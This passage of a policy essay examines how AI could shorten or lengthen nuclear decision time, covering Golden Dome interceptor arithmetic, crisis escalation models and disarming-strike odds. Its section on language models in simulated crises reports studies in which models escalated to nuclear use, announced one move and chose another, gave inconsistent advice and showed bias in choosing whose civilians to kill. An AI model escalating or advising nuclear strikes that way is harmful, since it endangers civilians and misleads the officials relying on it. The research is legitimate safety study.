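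If Russia treated this as a rule, its leaders would have many more alarms to judge. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, which could meet the condition on a literal reading, but Russia has not used nuclear weapons. The policy allows the president to order a launch but does not require it. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, describes ambiguity, coercive signals and early escalation as parts of Russia's approach to deterrence. She argues that AI systems designed around different ideas of deterrence could misread such signals even when working as intended. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia uses in its nuclear forces.

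The 2024 policy also lists missile defences, precision conventional weapons and strike drones among the dangers that Russia's nuclear forces should deter. These concerns are older and broader than those about AI. Better tracking would make precision weapons more threatening, but Russia's stated worries do not depend on it.

North Korea fears decapitation more directly. South Korea announced plans in 2016 to strike the North's leadership if it used nuclear weapons, and missiles from the South could arrive within minutes. North Korea has no known warning satellites, so it is poorly placed to launch on warning. Its 2022 law requires it to respond with nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if its command system is attacked. The law also allows it to use nuclear weapons when an attack seems imminent.

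"Automatically" could mean that a computer would fire the missiles or that a few commanders have standing orders to do so, and no public evidence shows which arrangement North Korea has. Either could give Kim Jong Un more time, since retaliation would not depend on his acting before a missile arrived. It also makes an attack on Kim alone less useful. An opponent that still wanted to strike would need to destroy the launchers at the same moment, so it would have more reason to attack before they dispersed. The greatest danger may be a conventional strike that cuts Kim's communications without killing him, leaving commanders to decide whether the law's condition applies.

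### Golden Dome

President Trump's January 2025 order for Golden Dome called for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their motors are still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, by Stein, Lewis and Lair, estimates that the system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth would need replacing each year as they fell out of orbit.

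The cost depends partly on how long officers have to decide. Stein and colleagues use the term "release time" for the interval between an enemy launch and the firing of an interceptor. It covers detection, assessment, any human decision and the signal to the satellite. Ignoring the time an interceptor takes to accelerate,

reach = (burn time − release time) × interceptor speed

Russia's Topol missile burns for about 180 seconds. In 1990, the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that an opponent could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds. The table assumes an interceptor speed of 4 km/s and missiles launched from a single point. It sets the number of interceptors needed at 100 for a release time of 45 seconds.

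| Release time | Reach, 180-second burn | Interceptors needed | Reach, 100-second burn | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 540 km | 100 | 220 km | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 600 km | 81 | 280 km | 62 |
| 15 seconds | 660 km | 67 | 340 km | 42 |

Saving 30 seconds would cut the number of interceptors needed by a third, or by more than half against the faster missile. This creates a strong financial reason to automate the decision to intercept. Stein and colleagues say a 15-second release would leave almost no time to decide, and that the system might attack peaceful space launches by mistake.

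That decision is separate from the president's decision to retaliate, which the defence could make less urgent. If the interceptors stopped a small attack, or a false alarm produced no warheads, the president would lose little by waiting. Russia or China, however, would have more reason to launch early and all at once. Suppose 20 orbiting interceptors are within reach of a missile field at any moment and each destroys one missile. If China rode out an attack and fired back with ten surviving missiles, none would get through. If it fired 100 before the attack arrived, 80 would.

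Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. Russia is already developing weapons designed to get round missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone, which SIPRI notes will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Weapons like these could restore a state's confidence that it can retaliate, without its leaders having to decide sooner. Zhang expects the size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

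### Testing automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system. They wanted to know whether a government might also automate its weapons to win a crisis. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

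Three survey experiments in Britain tested this with a scenario set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. President Putin threatens at least one nuclear strike at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO action. Participants estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear strike and said whether they would support using the missiles and aircraft despite the threat.

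| | 800 members of the public (September 2023) | About 1,060 members of the public (February 2024) | 117 members of Parliament (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of a nuclear strike if NATO acts | 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) |
| Willingness to act despite the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | 9 points lower with automation |
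| Expected chance of an accidental strike | 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

Automation made the members of Parliament less willing to act, even though it did not make them think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The members may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

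Making a threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. The 2025 version of the paper also includes a vague Russian warning that does not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised members of Parliament's estimate of the probability of a strike by about four points, and automating the threat added less than one more. A leader could therefore gain some of the benefit of an automated threat by making an explicit one, without the risk of building the automated system.

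The experiments also made the automated threat unusually easy to believe by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this, and its opponent might suspect a bluff. In the first public survey, 42 to 47 per cent of participants supported military action despite the explicit threats. Members of Parliament saw both versions of the threat, which makes a small sample more informative but may also have encouraged them to compare the two.

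Putin's imagined system is also much more dangerous than Perimeter, because it reacts to a report of conventional aircraft or missiles rather than to nuclear explosions. A false report could start a nuclear war before any Russian official had time to question it. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask participants whether Britain should raise its own nuclear alert level or strike first in response, so the results cannot show whether an automated threat would shorten decision time on the other side.

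## What happens when two alerted sides react to each other in a crisis

A threatened state's quickest ways to protect its forces include sending mobile launchers into hiding and preparing silo missiles for launch on warning. A rival can see many of these preparations. In a crisis, both states may take such steps on the same day, and each may treat the other's precautions as a sign of attack.

### How one precaution prompts another

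Suppose A sends its launchers out of garrison because it fears an attack. B uses AI to search satellite images and intercepted signals for unusual activity, and the software reports A's convoys as possible preparation for a strike. B's leaders send out their own launchers to be safe. A's software reports those convoys in turn, which gives A's leaders more reason to fear an attack.

How much the convoys should worry B depends on what else could explain them, as with an attack on a warning radar. Suppose B's leaders thought beforehand that there was a 5 per cent chance A was planning an attack. Suppose also that a state planning an attack would first disperse its launchers 95 per cent of the time, while a state that was only frightened would do so in 60 per cent of crises like this. The convoys should then raise B's estimate only from 5 to about 8 per cent.

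Software trained on peacetime data might give a very different answer. If it used a rate of only 1 per cent for how often a state with no plan to attack would disperse, it would put the chance of attack at 83 per cent. The right rate depends partly on B's recent actions, because A is more likely to disperse out of fear if B has just sent its own submarines to sea. The software can allow for this only if it has data on B's alerts, which B's armed forces may keep secret from the analysts who run it.

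Better detection should also let B see when A stops halfway or brings launchers home. But RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding the signals rivals send each other, especially signals of de-escalation. Software trained to detect launchers leaving garrison may have few examples of a deliberate pause to learn from.

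### One crisis at two speeds

An invented crisis illustrates the effect of speed. Two warships collide, and A orders its 100 launchers out of garrison as a precaution. The launchers leave at a steady rate and are all in hiding after three hours. A also starts drafting an explanation for B. Writing, translating, delivering and answering it takes six hours in total.

In the slow version, each side needs eight hours to detect a move by the other and two more to respond. In the fast version, AI cuts detection to 20 minutes, and the leaders respond 40 minutes later.

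| Hours after the collision | Slow detection | Fast detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A orders its launchers out | A orders its launchers out |
| 0:20 | B has seen nothing | B's software reports the convoys |
| 1:00 | B has seen nothing | B orders its own launchers out |
| 1:20 | B has seen nothing | A's software reports B's convoys |
| 2:00 | B has seen nothing | A starts moving warheads from storage to its silos |
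| 2:20 | B has seen nothing | B's software reports the warhead movements |
| 3:00 | A's last launchers are in hiding | B starts moving warheads to its own silos |
| 6:00 | The first exchange of messages is complete | The first exchange is complete, after four military moves |
| 8:00 | B's analysts report A's empty garrisons | Both sides may have missiles ready to launch on warning |
| 10:00 | B's leaders choose a response | |

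In the slow version, B reacts to its satellite data ten hours after A moves, so the two sides have time for a six-hour exchange of messages first. A's explanation might itself prompt B to disperse, but B would at least know what A said it was doing. In the fast version, moves come only an hour apart, so A's first message is three moves out of date by the time A has an answer.

In the fast version, B's leaders could still choose to wait, but they would have two reasons to hurry. First, as in the earlier dispersal example, the longer B waited, the fewer of A's launchers a disarming strike would catch. With missiles that take 30 minutes to arrive, a strike would catch 50 launchers if B fired at hour one and none if B fired after two and a half hours. In the slow version, B's satellites detect the dispersal five hours after the last launcher has gone. Second, B's own launchers need three hours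 to hide, so any delay would leave them exposed for longer.

If A really were preparing an attack and B detected it slowly, B's launchers would still be in garrison when the missiles landed. B's leaders might also know that their satellites were slow and react to rumours instead. Fast detection is most harmful when both sides are frightened and neither intends to attack, but B's leaders don't know whether that is the case.

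### Conventional war and AI decision support

This pressure can build even if neither state puts AI into its nuclear systems. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Those pledges do not cover all the conventional military software that shapes what leaders know about a crisis.

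SIPRI divides decision-support software by function. Descriptive systems organise data, for example by showing every known launcher on a map. Predictive systems estimate what an opponent will do, and prescriptive systems recommend a response. Even a map can make a leader more likely to escalate if it highlights the launchers that have moved and leaves out those that have not. SIPRI thinks AI can do well at predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but may fail at inferring intentions. Automation bias then makes a poor estimate harder to catch.

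AI also speeds up conventional war. Suppose A plans to attack 300 conventional targets in B, and six of them, such as radars and communications centres, also serve B's nuclear forces. If A can strike 20 targets a day, it hits one of the six every two and a half days on average. If AI helps A find and strike 150 a day, it hits three of the six each day. B's leaders may need a full day to work out whether one such attack was aimed at their nuclear forces. They can finish before the next one at the slower pace, but at the faster pace three more occur while they are still working on the first.

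Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, finds that the risks from this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities have not been thoroughly explored in national policies or international forums. Experts told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that nuclear decisions about targeting and escalation are becoming harder to keep separate from conventional ones. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information while speeding up escalation. Leaders who receive more reports and have less time to read them depend more on the people or AI systems that summarize them.

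### Experiments with people

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation designed by Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg, puts participants in the position of a US president. Warning systems report nuclear missiles heading for the United States, and the participant has 15 minutes to respond. The retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 million and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. Weiner and Kütt tested the simulation on Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

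While the study was under way, Kütt said that most participants chose an escalatory option and very few chose not to respond. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reprint of a Guardian article, also quotes Weiner as saying that people felt they were deciding under uncertainty. Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations, and concluded that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would act facing an incoming strike.

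The participants knew that nobody would die, and few of them probably had a president's experience or briefings. Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the simulation. Weiner and Kütt have since published transcripts of the participants' actions and interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), so other researchers can check their interpretation. The results are good evidence that many people will choose retaliation under this kind of pressure. To learn how much the deadline contributed, researchers would have to give a similar group the same scenario with an hour to decide.

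The options a leader is given may matter as much as the time available to choose. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports research in which many people chose not to launch when that option was explicit, but most chose some form of retaliation when it was not listed, even if they were deeply uneasy about it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues more generally that small contextual cues like those that affect supermarket shoppers' choices may also affect nuclear decisions. AI that drafts a leader's options in a few seconds could therefore do harm by leaving one out.

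RAND's 2020 wargame simulated a conventional conflict in which both AI and people made decisions. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. Doing this warns the other side but also leaves the commander less time to call off an attack. RAND describes the work as exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

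CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial, run as a set of crisis games in early 2023, that varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy, and players generally tried to combine diplomacy with economic and other kinds of pressure. This is useful evidence against the idea that leaders will panic simply because a rival has AI. But the trial compared players' choices, so it could have missed an effect on how soon they had to make them.

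In September 2025, SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm for diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Participants worked through three scenarios to judge whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens old ones. SIPRI reserved the findings for a later publication. Such discussions can reveal paths to escalation that one country's experts would overlook, but they do not measure how likely those paths are.

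### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also given the leaders' roles to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five GPT-4-era models. All five escalated in some form, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but the study set the pattern for later work.

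In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted simultaneously. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000.

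Nine games had no stated deadline. The other twelve had a stated turn after which the outcome would be final, and this deadline made a large difference to GPT-5.2.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the highest escalation score in each game | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes) |
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
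| Games won against other models | 0% | 75% |

Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and repeatedly failed to predict the change. A government might make the same mistake with a human rival that had stayed calm through earlier crises but now believed it would soon lose its launchers.

However, unlike a president's deadline, Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns left to avoid defeat, not the time to think. They are therefore more like the two and a half hours B has to catch A's launchers in the invented crisis than the seven minutes in Blair's schedule. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them at random, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

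The games also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory action. Only the side that had the accident was informed of it. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. Claude used nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games but never reached all-out war.

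Describing the danger did not reliably keep a model from escalating. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for preparations to strike first, and then de-escalated. In another, it described an extremely dangerous spiral and then chose a large nuclear campaign. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. The mildest action in any game was a return to the starting position.

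Other games have ended more peacefully. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes another set of runs in which nuclear use was usually limited and which most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

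League and Dawson suspect that the escalation in earlier studies may have come more from the goals given to the models than from the models themselves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training texts that contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson's games cannot settle the question, because each version was run only a few times and players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's players were given a list of moves. If League and Dawson are right, a military could get aggressive advice from a cautious model by asking it how to win.

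Jensen and colleagues tested more models under tighter control. Their benchmark contains 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five actions, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers and GLM in 23 per cent. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

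The answers often changed when Jensen and colleagues asked the same question again.

| Model | Questions with five identical answers | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
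| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |

Several officers who consult the same model may get different advice. Suppose the model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time on a given question. If five officers ask it separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will get that recommendation. An officer who does may not know that others got milder advice.

Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT and GLM. The effect on the other five was not statistically significant. The country being advised made a larger difference, with models choosing a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference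 may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

A model's recommendation can also depend on the language it reasons in, the nationality of the civilians at risk, and which model is used. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In an informal test of newer models, Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026) asked whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 people at home. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Fitoussi did not find the same pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, from the same family.

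Results from GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 may therefore be a poor guide to the models a government would use now. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the December post announcing the benchmark, covers only the same eight models and warns against treating the results as a ranking of their fitness for nuclear decision support.

These experiments can help a government learn how an advisory system might fail, but they are weak evidence about what presidents would do. Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether 23 per cent is high. They cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, a documented argument that the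 system is safe for that use.

### When more minutes help

Unlike a human leader, the models in the benchmark could not ask for more information before answering. Much of the value of extra time depends on whether a leader who asks would get a reply before the deadline.

In the invented crisis, B's leaders can gain evidence by waiting. After seeing A's convoys, they should have put the chance of a planned attack at about 8 per cent. Suppose a planned attack would have a 90 per cent chance of coming within six hours. If six hours pass without an attack, their estimate should fall below 1 per cent. Even if they had believed the software's figure of 83 per cent, they should lower their estimate to 33 per cent.

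A president facing a missile alarm learns little from a few minutes without an explosion, because real missiles would not have landed yet either. Radar confirmation, by contrast, raised the chance of a real attack from 9 to 91 per cent in the earlier example. Two extra minutes after the radar report would give the president time to use it, but two extra minutes before the radars can detect anything would add no such evidence.

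More time can also improve a decision without new facts about the enemy. A leader might notice that the list of options leaves out doing nothing, or reach an adviser who disagrees. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser quoted in NTI's *Risky Business*, sees little benefit in leaving the decision to the president alone when it is not urgent, and suggests requiring consultation with the cabinet and military advisers. But nobody has shown that a few more minutes with the same options and advisers would lead to better choices, and a leader could just as easily spend them reading more output from the software.

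With AI detection, B's leaders learn of A's dispersal 7 hours and 40 minutes earlier than they would with slow detection. If they used that time to exchange messages with A and watch what its launchers did next, they would make a better-informed decision than in the slow version. But they would have to leave their own launchers in garrison while they waited, which they are unlikely to do unless they trust that enough of their forces would survive an attack.

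## When AI could leave both sides with more time

The case that AI may do little harm to decision time also depends on states trusting that their weapons and leaders would survive an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that a state confident of its second-strike capability has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. It can retaliate anyway, so it gains little from a faster but less reliable system. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders has more to gain from speed.

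Both sides can also end up better off in the two-state model. Suppose A and B both rely on launch on warning because each expects only five of its 200 warheads to survive an attack. Each leader has 15 minutes to decide. If both use AI to save four minutes of assessment and neither moves its missiles, each leader has 19 minutes. If A then uses AI to design better decoys, and the number of warheads it expects to survive rises from five to 20, A can plan on riding out an attack and its leader has six hours to decide. B benefits too, because A is less likely to launch on a false alarm.

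### Why a confident state might hold back

Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI assume that armed forces will behave against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. For example, the United States decided not to make its new B-21 bomber an uncrewed nuclear aircraft.

Russia fits this argument less well. It has one of the two largest arsenals, yet it is developing the uncrewed Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since one could say that almost any strong nuclear power that took risks with AI felt weak in some other way. Horowitz also expects autocrats who distrust their officers to find automation more tempting, although such leaders may be equally unwilling to share control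 with a machine.

The introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* is more pessimistic, arguing that new technologies are undermining the assumption that leaders will be rational and deterred, partly by affecting decision makers' psychology. Horowitz accepts that there is still too little evidence to settle the matter.

The limited evidence from the United States supports Horowitz. Scharre and Depp describe nuclear AI as a low priority at the Pentagon. But they also report that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran, which reveals a gap in Horowitz's argument. A confident state may keep AI out of its launch decisions and still use it in the conventional networks that search for a rival's missiles, in which case its restraint would do little to reassure the rival.

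### A disarming strike has to work everywhere

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) that an attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying every weapon at once, while the defender adapts. They doubt that AI can overcome the physical limits on tracking launchers and submarines. They also note that some command bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them.

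Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of success at each of four tasks: sinking the submarines, destroying the mobile launchers, destroying the silos and preventing a launch on warning. If the tasks are independent, the chance of succeeding at all four is 81 per cent. Failing at even one could be disastrous, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview.

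Missile defence would help an attacker only if few of the rival's warheads survived the first strike. A system that stopped 80 per cent of incoming warheads would have an 11 per cent chance of stopping all of ten. The attacker also could not rehearse properly, because testing malware on the rival's real command network might look like the start of an attack. It would have to test the malware on a model built from incomplete information.

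Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, reaches a similar conclusion about large arsenals. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, means that each side can devastate the other even after being attacked. Glaser, a political scientist, notes that tens or low hundreds of warheads could destroy a society, so a large force can lose nearly all its warheads and still deter. The article introduces studies of new technologies, including small satellites and machine learning. Overall, the studies find that the United States' prospects of greatly limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation are "poor and declining".

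One serious reply is that the four tasks may not be independent. If one AI breakthrough improved all of them, the attacker might succeed at all four or none, so the overall chance of success could be close to 95 per cent.

The other is that some leaders might settle for less than a perfect strike. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes a long-standing disagreement about this. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A leader who thought nuclear war was already unavoidable might agree with them. The need for near-certainty therefore protects against an attack better in peacetime than in a severe crisis.

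### AI as an aid to concealment

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may improve deception more than it improves surveillance. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", leaving an attacker too uncertain to try a disarming strike.

Deception can limit an attacker's confidence no matter how good its sensors are. Suppose A's software appears to have located all of B's launchers, but A's planners think there is a 10 per cent chance that B has fed it false data. Their confidence in the result cannot exceed 90 per cent. More satellites would not help if B could deceive them in the same way. B does not need to carry out the deception, as long as A thinks it might have.

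According to Winter-Levy, Geist also argues that some of the tracking problems may be impossible to solve by computation, even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far. The argument about deception does not depend on this claim, because it requires only that AI help the hider about as much as the searcher.

But deception that protects B's launchers could also make it harder for A to see that B is standing down. If false data reached A's warning system, it might cause a false alarm. B gains the most time, at the least risk to A, by confusing A's search for individual launchers without disturbing the systems A uses to detect missile launches.

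AI could also give both sides more time by strengthening warning and communications. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk in this way if governments introduce it properly. Horowitz adds that uncrewed aircraft or submarines that can stay out for months might make retaliation more reliable for countries with few nuclear weapons. However, these vehicles would have no crew on board to notice a mistake.

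### Could a sudden lead open a window?

So far the argument has assumed that the defender has time to adapt, but a large AI lead could outpace a rival's countermeasures. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) adds that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make large numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors affordable.

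The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence is a losing investment. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

That reversal would require the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would only make the two weapons cost the same. Even that would be difficult, judging by the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites. They spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on production and the rest on research, development and administration. If AI made everything except production free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3.1–5.1 million. But Pimpale argues that much of the price of components also reflects design and testing. For example,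 a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can sell for more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

Pimpale's argument does not require every weapon to become that cheap, however. What matters is whether the attacker can use a new capability before the defender has an answer:

window = time to notice + time to adapt − time to field

The times in the table are illustrative, in months, and start from A's breakthrough.

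| A's breakthrough and B's answer | A can use it | B notices | B's answer is ready | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellites; B needs new submarines | 36 | 6 | 66 | 30 |
| New satellites; B needs decoys | 36 | 6 | 18 | None |
| Better software for existing data; B needs decoys | 6 | 18 | 30 | 24 |

The last row is the most troubling. Winter-Levy says that other states might not know if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collected. They would be much more likely to notice thousands of new underwater sensors. B could guard against an undetected breakthrough by using decoys and unpredictable routes every day, without waiting for evidence of one.

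Forecasts are a weak basis for assuming that B would have enough time. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher thought an algorithm that could do mathematical research was about 45 years away. By 2026, as Pimpale notes, OpenAI had already made discoveries in mathematics and physics. Armed forces usually change much more slowly than software, but that could delay a state's efforts to adapt as well as an attack.

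Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly reply that having such a capability would not make a leader willing to use it. A president told that AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon might not believe it, and could not test the claim without starting a war. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. But American leaders at the time did not face a rival that could launch a nuclear attack within minutes, so their restraint is weaker evidence of what a frightened leader would do now.

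A large lead may also be hard to get. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. It suggests that the leader might need to be many steps ahead, not just one, to dominate a rival. A well-resourced rival could catch up by stealing the leader's models, or slow the leader down by sabotage.

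Sabotage might prevent the window from opening, but it might also start a war. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if AGI did threaten nuclear deterrence, countries would take high-risk steps to preserve their ability to retaliate. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create an opportunity for a preventive strike.

### Doubt deters one side and frightens the other

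The optimists and pessimists are partly answering different questions. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly ask whether an attacker would dare to strike. Pimpale also asks what the other side would do before any strike, and expects states that doubt their deterrents to rely more on launch on warning even before a rival finishes its projects.

Suppose both governments think there is a 50 per cent chance that A can destroy B's forces. The equal chance of devastating retaliation should deter A. But a 50 per cent risk of losing its deterrent is far more than cautious planners in B would accept, so B may move to launch on warning even though A has no intention of attacking.

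Winter-Levy and Lalwani recognise that states may act on exaggerated fears of AI. Some responses they expect from states, such as removing steps from the launch process, would make an accidental launch more likely even if deterrence survived. Driving launchers faster would make them harder to hit but more likely to crash.

The optimists' best answer is that a frightened state may instead choose better concealment or a larger arsenal, which preserve the option to wait.

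### Four conditions

Both sides are more likely to keep or gain time if their forces are large and varied. Variety matters as much as size, because a method that could find every launcher on land might still miss a submarine.

Slower progress in tracking gives the defender more time to adapt. But for AI inside a state's own nuclear systems, Horowitz thinks fast progress could be safer, because reliable software might arrive before accidents happened. Very slow progress could also be safe, because militaries would see that the software was not ready. The danger is greatest when software is good enough to attract buyers but still has serious flaws.

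It also helps if each side can see what the other is building. New satellites may alarm a rival, but the rival knows what to prepare for. If the new system is secret software, the rival may prepare for a capability that does not exist.

Finally, leaders need good reason to trust their own warning systems. Shanahan warns that AI used throughout the command system and outside it may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

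### Four pairs of states

These conditions differ greatly between rivals. The table leaves out visibility because no government reveals how well its software can track another state's nuclear weapons.

| Rivals | Forces | Ability to keep up | Warning | Outcome the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Large and varied on both sides | Russia is behind in AI but has many countermeasures | Strong in the United States, doubtful in Russia | Little change |
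| United States and China | Large in the United States, growing quickly in China | Both are strong in AI | Strong in the United States, newer in China | Less time for China, at least at first |
| India and Pakistan | Small | India has more resources | Very short flight times | Less time, especially for Pakistan |
| United States and North Korea | Very unequal | North Korea is far behind | North Korea has no known warning satellites | Less time for North Korea |

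The United States and Russia have the most protection against a disarming strike. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. An attack that destroyed 97 per cent of a force that size would leave about 46, within the range that Glaser considers catastrophic. Both countries can already launch on warning, so they have less waiting time for AI to reduce. Better assessment could give each a few more minutes, but to gain much more they would have to give up the option to launch on warning, and neither seems likely to.

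Russia's weakness in AI could still cause problems. In an earlier blog post, Pimpale says Russia lacks a domestic AI industry and treats the country only as a possible target of a disarming strike. If Russian leaders thought they were falling behind, they might rely more on weapons like Poseidon. The doubtful state of Russia's warning satellites is a more immediate problem because it makes a false alarm harder to rule out. Better software could help, but it could not replace a missing satellite.

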